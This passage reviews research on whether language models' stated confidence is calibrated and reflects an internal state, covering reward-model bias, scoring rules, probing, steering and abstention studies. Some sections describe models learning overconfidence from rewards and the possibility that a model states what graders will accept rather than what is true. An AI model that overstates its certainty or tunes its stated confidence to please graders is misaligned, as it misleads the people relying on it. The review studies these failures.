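### Imitating a calibrated speaker

Even before today's assistants, researchers worried that a model's stated confidence might be only a way of speaking. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters, to add a confidence such as "61%" to its answers to arithmetic questions. The training set had about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction, each labelled with GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question.

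The researchers then tested the model on other types of question. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220. Always stating the one confidence level that worked best in training would have scored 0.341. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the constant confidence level scored 0.153, so the training gave no advantage there.

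The warning Keeling and Street quote about a model that merely imitates a calibrated person comes from this paper's introduction. Lin and colleagues thought such imitation unlikely for GPT-3, because its strengths in arithmetic differ from people's. GPT-3's stated confidence did better than a simple classifier that used only the operation, the number of digits and the number format, though only slightly better on questions with several right answers. Replacing confidence labels such as "lowest" and "highest" with first names such as "john" and "sam" very slightly improved the results. People don't use "sam" to express a level of confidence, so GPT-3 must have learned that use from the training examples.

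But all questions of the same type had the same confidence label. A correct answer to 10 × 10 could be labelled with low confidence because GPT-3 usually got two-digit multiplication wrong. The training therefore taught GPT-3 which types of question were hard for it, but never rewarded it for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within a type.

Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023), in *Navigating the Grey Area*, examined what a model could learn about confidence from human writing. They inserted 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "Maybe it's", before the answer to trivia questions. GPT-3 was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt, but 40% after expressions of certainty. GPT-4 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

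To look for a cause, Zhou and colleagues searched a popular training dataset for posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites.

| Phrases | Uses per million words in questions | Uses per million words in answers |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sure", "It must be" | 280 | 104 |
| "It could be", "Maybe it's" | 222 | 436 |

People asking for help often wrote things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who knew more used "I think" to correct them politely. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only three claimed complete certainty. The researchers didn't retrain a model on altered text, so they couldn't show that these habits caused the drop in accuracy. But the counts show that people often use words of confidence for social purposes, so a model that learned these words from such text would not necessarily use them to report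 probabilities.

### Rewards for sounding sure

Many developers base rewards on human preferences. People compare pairs of replies, and a separate reward model learns to predict which one they would choose. It then scores the assistant's replies during reinforcement learning.

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether reward models score replies higher just for stating high confidence. They made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence score to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the confident copy higher, even when people had originally rejected the reply. The researchers also compared two assistants with earlier versions from before preference training. On a common-sense quiz, the earlier versions stated a wide range of confidences, while the later ones mostly stated numbers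 near the top of the scale.

Leng and colleagues then retrained a reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that people had chosen and low confidence on replies they had rejected. Llama 3 8B trained with this reward had an ECE 6.4 points lower on school mathematics than the same model trained with the ordinary reward, and was slightly more accurate. This is better evidence that the reward causes overconfidence than the before-and-after comparison, because only the new reward addressed the bias directly.

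Their other repair leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores:

new reward = r + 2(r − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r is the score of the reply without its confidence, m is the recent average score, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Higher confidence raises the reward when r is above m and lowers it when r is below m. The method reduced calibration error in practice, but its reward is not a proper scoring rule. The reward for any given reply is linear in s, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. Also, r measures how highly the reward model rates the reply, which need not depend on whether the reply is true.

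The reward models may have learned to penalize doubt more than to reward certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people were biased against hedges, but that expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in the replies they rejected than in those they chose. A reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03 and statements with added certainty 0.82. An assistant trained on such preferences would learn to drop "I think" without necessarily adding "I'm certain", and readers could still take its plain statements as confident.

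*One Bias After Another* (2026) found that newer reward models are still commonly biased against expressed uncertainty. The researchers identified a pattern of internal activity associated with hedging and used it to correct the models. After the correction, the models rated hedges on wrong answers more favourably, but still preferred a direct answer when they had ranked the underlying answers correctly.

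### Rewarding honest confidence

When a question has an answer key, a developer can reward calibration directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, gave a model 1 point for a right answer and subtracted the squared error of its stated confidence:

reward = y − (q − y)²

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

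p − [(q − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (q − p)²

The model's average reward is highest when it states q = p. That average is then p², so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With a logarithmic penalty, choosing that answer would not always be best. A model that deliberately gave a wrong answer with 0% confidence would get 0, while one that honestly stated 50% confidence in an answer with an even chance of being right would average 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19.

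Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so that the model often lacked information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

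| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE | HotpotQA: AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | Other sets: ECE | Other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poor, even though base models from the same family were well calibrated by sampling agreement. Agreement among a base model's sampled answers can therefore track its accuracy even when its stated confidence carries little information. The model rewarded only for right answers did no better. Its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50, as expected if it stated almost 100% confidence every time.

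The scoring rule almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA, the question set used in training. The improvement carried over only partly to the other sets, where the ECE was 0.21, about half the base model's but seven times the error on HotpotQA. Discrimination carried over better, with an AUROC of 0.68 on the new sets and 0.69 on HotpotQA. Damani and colleagues also report that the trained model less often gave high confidence to contradictory answers, though they had not rewarded this directly. All the tests had answer keys, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to confidence in philosophical claims.

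### Confidences that a model never tries

Rewards can affect only the responses a model produces during training. Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B learned to shift its confidence among a few numbers it used often. They traced the problem to the model's habits before reinforcement learning, which they call its confidence prior. Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies, and tended to give high numbers even when their answers were wrong.

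Training adjusts the chance of stating each number by an amount proportional to

(how often the model states it) × (its expected reward − the average reward)

If the best confidence on a question is 30% but the model states 30% in only one of 1,000 replies, the first factor, the probability of stating it, is 0.001, and training hardly moves the model towards it. A model can therefore remain overconfident even when the reward favours honesty.

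The proposed remedy is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The researchers had the model answer each question 50 times and set a target confidence for each reply, halfway between the model's accuracy on that question and the reply's own score (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model answered 20 of the 50 correctly, the target was 70% for its right answers and 20% for its wrong ones. Across all 50 replies, these targets still average 40%, the model's accuracy. The researchers used equal numbers of replies at each target, so that the model was trained on the whole range of confidence levels, and didn't train it to imitate the reasoning in wrong replies.

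The table compares Qwen3-8B before training, after training with Damani and colleagues' reward, and after this extra round followed by the same training.

| Training | Eight mathematics sets: ECE | Eight mathematics sets: AUROC | Eight other sets: ECE | Eight other sets: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.344 | 0.719 | 0.469 | 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 0.145 | 0.824 | 0.312 | 0.694 |
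| Extra round, then the same reward | 0.086 | 0.863 | 0.182 | 0.713 |

AUROC didn't rise on the training problems during reinforcement learning, but on the final tests it was clearly higher than for the untrained model. All the training had been in mathematics, and calibration was worse on unfamiliar subjects, as in the study by Damani and colleagues. The extra round of fine-tuning alone reduced ECE but lowered AUROC on those subjects from 0.657 to 0.612, because it had taught the model to state lower confidence without teaching it when to do so.

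### A failed experiment and its rescue

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in a single reply information similar to what agreement among many sampled replies provides. This attempt also failed because there were too few low confidence scores. Before training, the model gave near-maximum confidence on 98% of trivia questions, and its AUROC was 0.554.

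Cacioli preregistered the method. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. The plan was to keep only the questions on which the model's most common answer was right, to avoid training it on errors. After training, AUROC had fallen to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the preregistered rules, these results meant the project should stop.

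The filter had removed nearly all the low-confidence examples. Most of the 1,107 remaining questions had a target of 95%, so the model could fit them well by stating 95% every time. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions, and AUROC rose to 0.774 on new trivia questions. A control model trained on the same answers, but with the targets shuffled between questions, reached only 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on pairing each question with its own target, not merely on learning to state low confidence more often.

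But the rescued model gave its confidence as either 5% or 95% in almost every reply, about equally often. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so both confidence levels were about 18 points too extreme. It had learned to sort its answers into a less accurate group and a more accurate one, but was still badly calibrated. Its accuracy also stayed about seven points below the original model's, so training had changed the answers as well as the confidence in them. Cacioli changed the method after seeing the first result, tested one model with one random seed, and describes the finding as exploratory.

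The method's training targets measured how often the model was right, which requires an answer key, rather than how often its sampled answers agreed with each other. For philosophical questions, a developer could train on agreement alone. The model might then learn to state 95% confidence in one-boxing in Newcomb's problem because it always picks one box. That figure would accurately describe its behaviour without showing that one-boxing is rational.

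### What developers ask for

Developers also publish guidance on how their models should express uncertainty. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence. Claude should treat moral questions with the humility appropriate to open empirical ones, and spread its uncertainty across ethical views instead of adopting a fixed framework. On contested political questions, it should by default give balanced information and not volunteer its own opinions. Anthropic also warns against false balance where the evidence is clear.

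OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, says they should express uncertainty in a way that is useful to the reader and describe the main views on contested subjects fairly. Its first version, from May 2024, ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

When a model should hedge depends on the score given to each outcome, not only on how the outcomes are ranked. Suppose a developer gives a confident right answer 2 points, a hedged right answer 1, declining 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −2. An answer with probability p of being right then scores 4p − 2 on average if stated confidently and 2p − 1 if hedged. Confidence is best when p is above 50% and declining is best when p is below 50%, so hedging is never best. If a confident wrong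 answer loses 4 points instead of 2, hedging is best when p is between 50% and 75%. If nobody knows which answer is right, as with the existence of moral facts, a grader can't apply the ranking.

A grader can still check whether a reply describes several views fairly and avoids dogmatism, in line with the rest of the guidance. It is therefore much easier to reward a reply's manner than the accuracy of its confidence.

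### Why philosophical hedges may sound alike

Suppose graders like replies to philosophical questions best when they sound moderately confident, at about 60%. A simple version of the resulting reward is

reward = −(q − 0.6)²

The best confidence is 60% for every claim because the formula depends on neither the claim nor what the model represents about it. Two models with opposite epistemic states would therefore learn to state the same number. Under the reward of Damani and colleagues, the best number changes with the model's chance of being right.

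Real graders would probably be less uniform and prefer more doubt on more controversial questions, but a model could satisfy them by learning how divided philosophers are. The guidance doesn't require this, since it calls for calibration as well as balance. But training can reward a model for appearing calibrated on questions where nobody can measure whether it is.

Training on factual questions might still improve a model's stated confidence on philosophical ones. A model that has learned to express how sure it is as a number on trivia and mathematics could use the same skill on a claim about free will, even if nobody ever scored it on such claims. This is more plausible because the skill has partly carried over to other new subjects. But preference training might also have taught the model a separate habit for philosophical questions, which would override the skill.

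Even if calibration learned on factual questions carries over to philosophical ones, it isn't clear whether the model would be reporting the probability that its answer is true or the probability that a grader will mark it correct. For a question about a capital city, these are almost the same, so a model could earn the same rewards by learning to estimate either one. They can differ on the question of whether there are moral facts, because a grader might go by the majority of philosophers, who could be wrong. More training on capital cities would improve both estimates without showing which one the model had learned to state.

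## Tests of whether stated confidence reports an internal state

When a model says it is 60% sure there are moral facts, we can't tell from the number alone whether the model is reporting an epistemic state or only using a trained manner of speaking. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in models' internal activity and in their behaviour, such as whether they decline to answer when their confidence is low. The right evidence to look for depends on what it means for a model to be confident, which is the subject of Keeling and Street's 2024 paper.

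### Whether models have degrees of belief

Keeling and Street argue that scientists who call a model "75% confident" usually mean it literally. Scientists also attribute to models confidence in claims about the world, such as who directed a film, which suggests that the phrase is not just shorthand for which words are likely to come next. Keeling and Street also argue against reading the phrase to mean only that the model can produce a useful number, because many of these scientists want to build honest models, and a model that merely imitated a calibrated person would produce useful numbers without being honest.

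They also claim that models may well have degrees of belief, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They define a degree of belief as a mental state that, together with desires, explains behaviour. For example, someone who is 90% sure of rain and wants to stay dry takes an umbrella. If such a state is defined by what it does rather than what it is made of, a computer could have one.

Some evidence comes from classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street accept that the activity contains information about truth, but point out that something other than belief could carry it. If a model had desires about the world that were stronger for true statements, the classifier would still work. Even if the model does have beliefs, they might be all-or-nothing instead of a matter of degree.

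Keeling and Street also argue that the usual measurements may fail even if models do have degrees of belief, since a stated number is a random draw and token probabilities apply to words rather than claims. Agreement between sampled answers depends on temperature and on top-p, a setting that limits each draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. A low p makes the answers more alike, so they suggest setting it to 1, which excludes no tokens.

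The best reply is that this sets too high a standard. No single reply or token probability equals a degree of belief, but it only has to vary with one to be a useful measure. Keeling and Street themselves say that a person's reports only approximate the person's actual confidence, and accept that averaging many of a model's reports might work similarly. Their definition also suggests a test. If degrees of belief explain behaviour, researchers should be able to find an internal state that affects both a model's stated confidence and what the model does.

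### Reading accuracy and confidence from a model's activity

A model represents text as long lists of numbers, which its layers update in turn. A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts something from one of these lists:

prediction = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h's are numbers that describe the model's internal activity. A researcher chooses the weights (the w's) and the constant b to fit examples with known outcomes. The weights define a direction, and the prediction rises as the model's activity moves in that direction. The probe is the researcher's tool and is not part of the model's own calculations.

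In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 50 tries, and another to predict the confidence the model would state. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, with questions about mathematics, trivia, exam subjects and common misconceptions. In the base version of Qwen, the accuracy probe's output correlated with actual accuracy at 0.80, even though the prompt hadn't mentioned confidence.

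Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. The similarity was below 0.04 at every layer of this model. They conclude that the model probably represents how likely it is to be right separately from the confidence it will state.

Perpendicular directions can still represent related quantities. Height and weight are perpendicular axes on a graph, but taller people tend to weigh more. Miao and Ungar therefore made further comparisons. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its predictive power. Yet the strongest correlation they could find between the two signals was 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, which is weak but not zero. They also computed a confidence direction by subtracting the average activity on low-confidence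 questions from the average on high-confidence ones, and did the same for accuracy. These directions had a similarity of up to 0.26. The two signals are largely separate, though the degree of separation depends on the method.

When the prompt asked for both a confidence and a solution, this last similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model treats signs of effort as signs of confidence. But written reasoning can't have caused the reversal, because their prompt asked for the confidence first and they recorded the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

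### Changing stated confidence by steering

A probe can detect a signal that the model doesn't use. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* found a case of this in Gemma 3 27B. Probes could predict the model's stated confidence from its activations at several points in the prompt, but changing the activations at those points had no effect on the confidence it stated.

Steering adds a direction to the model's activity while it writes, to test whether a signal affects its output. To find a direction for stated confidence, Miao and Ungar asked each question with 11 versions of the prompt. One included a note that the model was extremely uncertain of its mathematical abilities, and another had no such note. For each question, they subtracted the model's average activity when it stated less than 25% confidence from its average activity when it stated more than 75%. The table shows the effect of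 steering on average stated confidence in mathematics.

| Model | Direction subtracted | No steering | Direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 23% | 65% | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29% | 66% | 93% |

The directions found in mathematics also worked on the other subjects, though only weakly in Qwen. Directions found in the base models changed the confidence of the assistants built from those models, so post-training had not removed whatever the directions act on.

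Steering shows that these directions affect the stated confidence, but it doesn't show what they represent. The prompts used to find them told the model how cautious or confident to be while the question stayed the same. A direction found this way could represent a cautious or confident manner of speaking, and steering along it would still change the stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to estimate the model's chance of answering each mathematics question correctly, and chose the amount of steering expected to bring its stated confidence to that level. ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. They conclude that stated confidence is poorly calibrated because models fail to report information they have.

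The result shows that the information was available before the model answered. But the improvement depended on a probe that the researchers trained on known answers, so it is not evidence that a model's ordinary statements draw on this information. The probe may also have detected how hard a problem was in general, in which case the result would be weak evidence about the particular model's abilities.

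### Confidence stored just after the answer

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while answering and store the result. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, tested these possibilities on the company's Gemma 3 27B, mainly with trivia questions. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and then a request for the model's confidence. A language model's activity at each point depends only on the text up to that point, so if activity at the line break affects the stated confidence, the model must have formed at least part of that confidence before the request.

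The researchers intervened in several ways:

- Steering the activity at the line break changed the stated confidence, while steering at the very next token did nothing.
- Replacing the activity for the answer's tokens with an average, which hid the answer from the model, reduced its confidence to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back part of the confidence.
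- Copying the line-break activity from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, although the text stayed the same. Copying it from another high-confidence question did not.
- Preventing the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its confidence, from drawing directly on the question and answer changed about 10% of replies, no more than a control did. Cutting it off from the line break changed up to 21%.

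The last effect appeared only with a short prompt. With a longer prompt, cutting off the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information could also travel through the many tokens in between. The results suggest that Gemma forms a confidence estimate as it answers, stores it mainly at the line break and retrieves it when prompted to state it. The researchers found a similar pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They consider this the main route to stated confidence in their tests, but not necessarily the only one.

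This is evidence against the simplest version of the learned-style reading, in which the number depends only on the kind of question, because Gemma's number also depended on its answer. The number was not simply a measure of token probability either. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%.

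The DeepMind researchers describe the stored signal as a sophisticated self-evaluation. But activity that predicts a stated number may reflect anything that influences the number, including a habit of giving certain numbers. Token probability also separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did (AUROC 0.75 against 0.71), so whatever else influenced the stated number did not make it more accurate.

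A follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), reports that the same stored signal helps models detect their mistakes and predicts which ones they can correct. A signal that measured only how strongly a model favoured its answer could not do this, because the chosen answer is by definition the one the model favoured most.

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes a more general sceptical view, that apparent self-monitoring is a by-product of models copying complex patterns of behaviour from their training data. The stored signal doesn't refute this view, because a model could have learned to form and store such a signal from that data. But a learned process can still respond to the model's own chance of being right, and stated confidence that did so would not be just a copied style.

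### Whether confidence affects what a model does

Keeling and Street's definition also requires confidence to influence behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether confidence leads models to abstain. They gave 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. They also tested Llama 3.1 70B but left it out of the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

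The experiment had four phases. In phase 1, the models had to choose one of four answers, and the researchers recorded both token probability and stated confidence. In phase 2, the models saw the same questions with a fifth option, abstaining, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was right on 69% of those it answered, compared with 64% of the full set in phase 1.

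GPT-4o's confidence in phase 1 predicted when it would abstain in phase 2. After the researchers adjusted token probability to match accuracy on other questions, a rise of 10 points went with a fall of about 12 points in the chance of abstaining. GPT-4o might simply have abstained on hard questions or on certain subjects, so they controlled for three other features:

- difficulty, measured by GPT-4o's accuracy over 20 runs with the options in different orders;
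- how closely the question matched text retrieved from Wikipedia;
- ten numerical summaries of the question's wording and subject.

Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of any of these features. The ten summaries captured only 23% of the variation between questions, so they only partly controlled for wording and subject. A habit of caution about particular kinds of question could therefore still explain part of the result.

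In phase 3, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma's activity towards low or high confidence. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and on 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. The researchers present this as direct evidence that confidence drives abstention.

The way they built the steering direction weakens that conclusion. They compared questions on which Gemma's confidence in its best answer far exceeded its confidence in abstaining with questions on which the two were closer. But they measured confidence in abstaining as the adjusted probability of choosing the fifth option, which was to abstain. The direction therefore partly represents a tendency to abstain, and steering along it would change how often Gemma abstained even if confidence in the answers had no influence. They also attribute 67% of the steering effect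 to a shift in confidence, but their measure of that shift includes the probability of abstaining. A cleaner test would take the direction from phase 1, when the models couldn't abstain, and check whether steering along it changed how often they abstained in phase 2.

In phase 4, the prompt told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold between 0% and 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and its confidence from phase 1 still predicted which questions it would answer. But it was much more cautious than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly responded to the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and used the one that made it abstain most at a threshold of 100%. The models could use their confidence to follow an abstention rule, but how they applied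 it varied between models and, at least for Gemma, with the wording.

Stated confidence also helped to predict abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probability and difficulty. It was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, and the two measures had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4. Stated confidence would be unlikely to help predict abstention in this way if it had no connection to anything that affects behaviour.

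But an internal state can affect behaviour without being accurate. Gemma's activity just before it answered only modestly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59). Any further information about correctness in that activity did not help predict abstention. Gemma therefore abstained according to its confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified.

Miao and Ungar predicted accuracy from a model's activity much more successfully than Kumaran and colleagues did. Miao and Ungar's probe predicted average accuracy over many attempts, whereas Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict whether a single answer to an obscure factual question was right. Large differences in difficulty between questions would make average accuracy easier to predict, even if the activity contained little information about an individual answer.

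### General difficulty and self-knowledge

A model's stated confidence can predict its success without reflecting anything particular to that model. Suppose two models each correctly answer 80 of 100 easy questions and 20 of 100 hard ones, but differ in which ones they get right. Both state 80% confidence on every easy question and 20% on every hard one. Both are perfectly calibrated and have an AUROC of 0.80. Yet each model's confidence predicts the other model's success exactly as well as its own, because it reflects only how hard the questions are.

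Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether they could answer questions from six sets covering general knowledge, exam subjects, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The researchers compared the models' yes-or-no replies with their actual performance on the questions.

If stated confidence reflects a model's own abilities, a model that predicts it can answer a question should tend to do better on it than a model that predicts it can't. Moran and Whiting measured this with a rank correlation, which is positive if the more confident model tends to do better and zero if differences in confidence don't predict differences in performance. Averaged over all pairs of models, the correlation was 0.037 for general knowledge, 0.025 for olympiad mathematics and 0.072 for MATH,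 another mathematics set. On every set except MATH, the correlation disappeared when they compared only models with similar overall accuracy. A strong model that often predicts success and a weak one that often predicts failure can produce a positive correlation even if neither can predict which particular questions it will answer correctly.

On MATH, the relationship came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it before answering. Moran and Whiting don't count this as self-knowledge, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. The distinction matters less to users, because confidence based on an attempt can still indicate how well that model's attempt went.

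The researchers also asked one typical model per question set (two for general knowledge) for the same yes-or-no judgement 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. The table gives the AUROC of three predictors of whether the model was right: this confidence, the average judgement of all the models, and a simple classifier. The classifier used surface features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its confidence, such as length and words like "maybe" and "stuck".

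| Question set | Model | Its own judgements | Average of all models | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Gemini Flash | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| MATH | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Exam subjects | GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| General knowledge | Claude 3 Haiku | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| General knowledge | GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

In each case, the average of all the models predicted a model's success at least about as well as its own judgements did. The classifier outperformed the model's own judgements in four of the five rows. Moran and Whiting take this as a sign that the reasoning contains information that the final yes or no does not reflect, similar to the unused information Miao and Ungar found in models' activity. But the classifier had learned from known answers which features went with mistakes, and on the law questions it reached 0.66 from the question alone.

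Yes-or-no replies may also have hidden small differences, because a model that is 55% sure and one that is 99% sure would both say yes. The individual knowledge that Kadavath and colleagues found was worth only about six percentage points, which yes-or-no replies could easily hide.

The apparent conflict with the DeepMind experiments may be partly due to when the models were asked. Moran and Whiting mostly asked about questions the model had not yet tried, whereas the confidence in the DeepMind experiments came from an answer or followed one. Producing an answer could give a model information about its chance of being right. Moran and Whiting also asked models that had answered correctly whether they could have done so without the supporting text. The overall pattern was similar, but the models were still judging a hypothetical attempt. Asking the same models for a percentage confidence before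 and after an actual attempt would be a better test.

### Hedges compared with behaviour

Faithful calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and its own uncertainty, whether or not its answer is right. A model that gives the same wrong answer in 95 of 100 samples and says it is almost certain is faithfully calibrated but wrong. Earlier studies, including MetaFaith (2025), judged models' hedges by how decisive they sound to people and found that the hedges reflected the models' uncertainty poorly. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) considered whether a model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently, in which case users could learn what it means by the word.

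They defined the meaning of a hedge as the average confidence behind the sentences that contain it:

meaning of hedge E = (1/S) Σ conf(s)

Here S is the number of sentences containing the hedge, and conf(s) is the share of the model's other sampled answers that don't contradict sentence s. If "I think" appears in four sentences with confidences of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60%, it means their average, 75%, for that model on that dataset.

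Liu and Cohan calculated these meanings for 13 models on 11 datasets. They then used each hedge's meaning on one set of questions to predict the confidence behind new sentences containing it. For GPT-5, the average error was 11 points on new questions from the same dataset and 26 points on other datasets. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the errors were 8 and 12 points. The hedges' meanings were therefore fairly stable within a dataset, but for most models they changed a lot between datasets.

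The order of the hedges seemed more stable, but for two of the models this was largely because Liu and Cohan counted plain statements as a kind of hedge. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that a model's hedges came in the same order, from least to most confident, on every dataset. With plain statements included, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.86. Without them, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.39. These two models distinguished consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between one hedge and another. The much smaller Qwen3-1.7B was an exception, with a score that stayed at about 0.78.

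Different hedges also went with similar levels of confidence. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of these levels was on average only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model. For most models, the same hedge tended to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model was more accurate, so a user who learned what "probably" meant on easy questions would tend to overestimate the model's confidence on hard ones. This pattern fits a learned style that depends only partly on the model's uncertainty.

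Keeling and Street's doubts about sampling agreement apply here too. A poor match could mean that the hedges are unreliable, or that sampling agreement is a poor measure of a model's uncertainty. The result also does not conflict with the finding that stated confidence predicts abstention. Kumaran and colleagues had the models choose from ten phrases, each with a probability range in the prompt, such as 60–70% for "Likely", whereas Liu and Cohan let the models choose their own words. A model may respond to its uncertainty when it has a fixed scale but use hedges loosely in ordinary writing.

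### Applying the tests to philosophical claims

All these experiments used questions with accepted answers, so none tested confidence in a disputed claim such as "there are moral facts". Some of the methods would work without an answer key. Researchers could ask a model to assess that claim, then hide the claim from the model's later processing while leaving the topic visible, as the DeepMind researchers hid Gemma's answers. If the stated confidence hardly changed, it would depend mainly on the topic. If it changed a lot, the model would be responding to the claim itself, though possibly only to how popular the claim is.

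An accuracy probe needs an answer key. Researchers could train a probe on factual questions and apply it to philosophical claims, but they could not check its predictions or tell whether it detects truth or only what people accept.

Moran and Whiting's comparison between models has a similar limit, because nobody can say which model did better on a philosophical question. Researchers could still check whether models rank a list of philosophical claims in the same order of confidence. A shared order might come from their training text or from the strength of the arguments, so it would not show which explanation was right. If one model's order differed from the others', that would at least show that its confidence was not simply copied from a common source.

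Abstention on philosophical questions is easy to measure but hard to interpret. Developers ask models to hold back their opinions on some contested subjects, so a model might decline to answer because of the subject rather than low confidence. To tell these apart, researchers would need to compare claims on the same subject and check whether the model declined more often when it had earlier given the claim a probability near 50%.

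Faithful calibration doesn't require an answer key either, but the usual way of measuring it could penalise reasonable doubt. If a model takes one box every time it is given Newcomb's problem, its sampling agreement is 100%, so "I lean towards one-boxing" counts as unfaithful. But the model may still be unsure of its choice. It might be better to compare the model's hedges with how easily good counterarguments change its answer.
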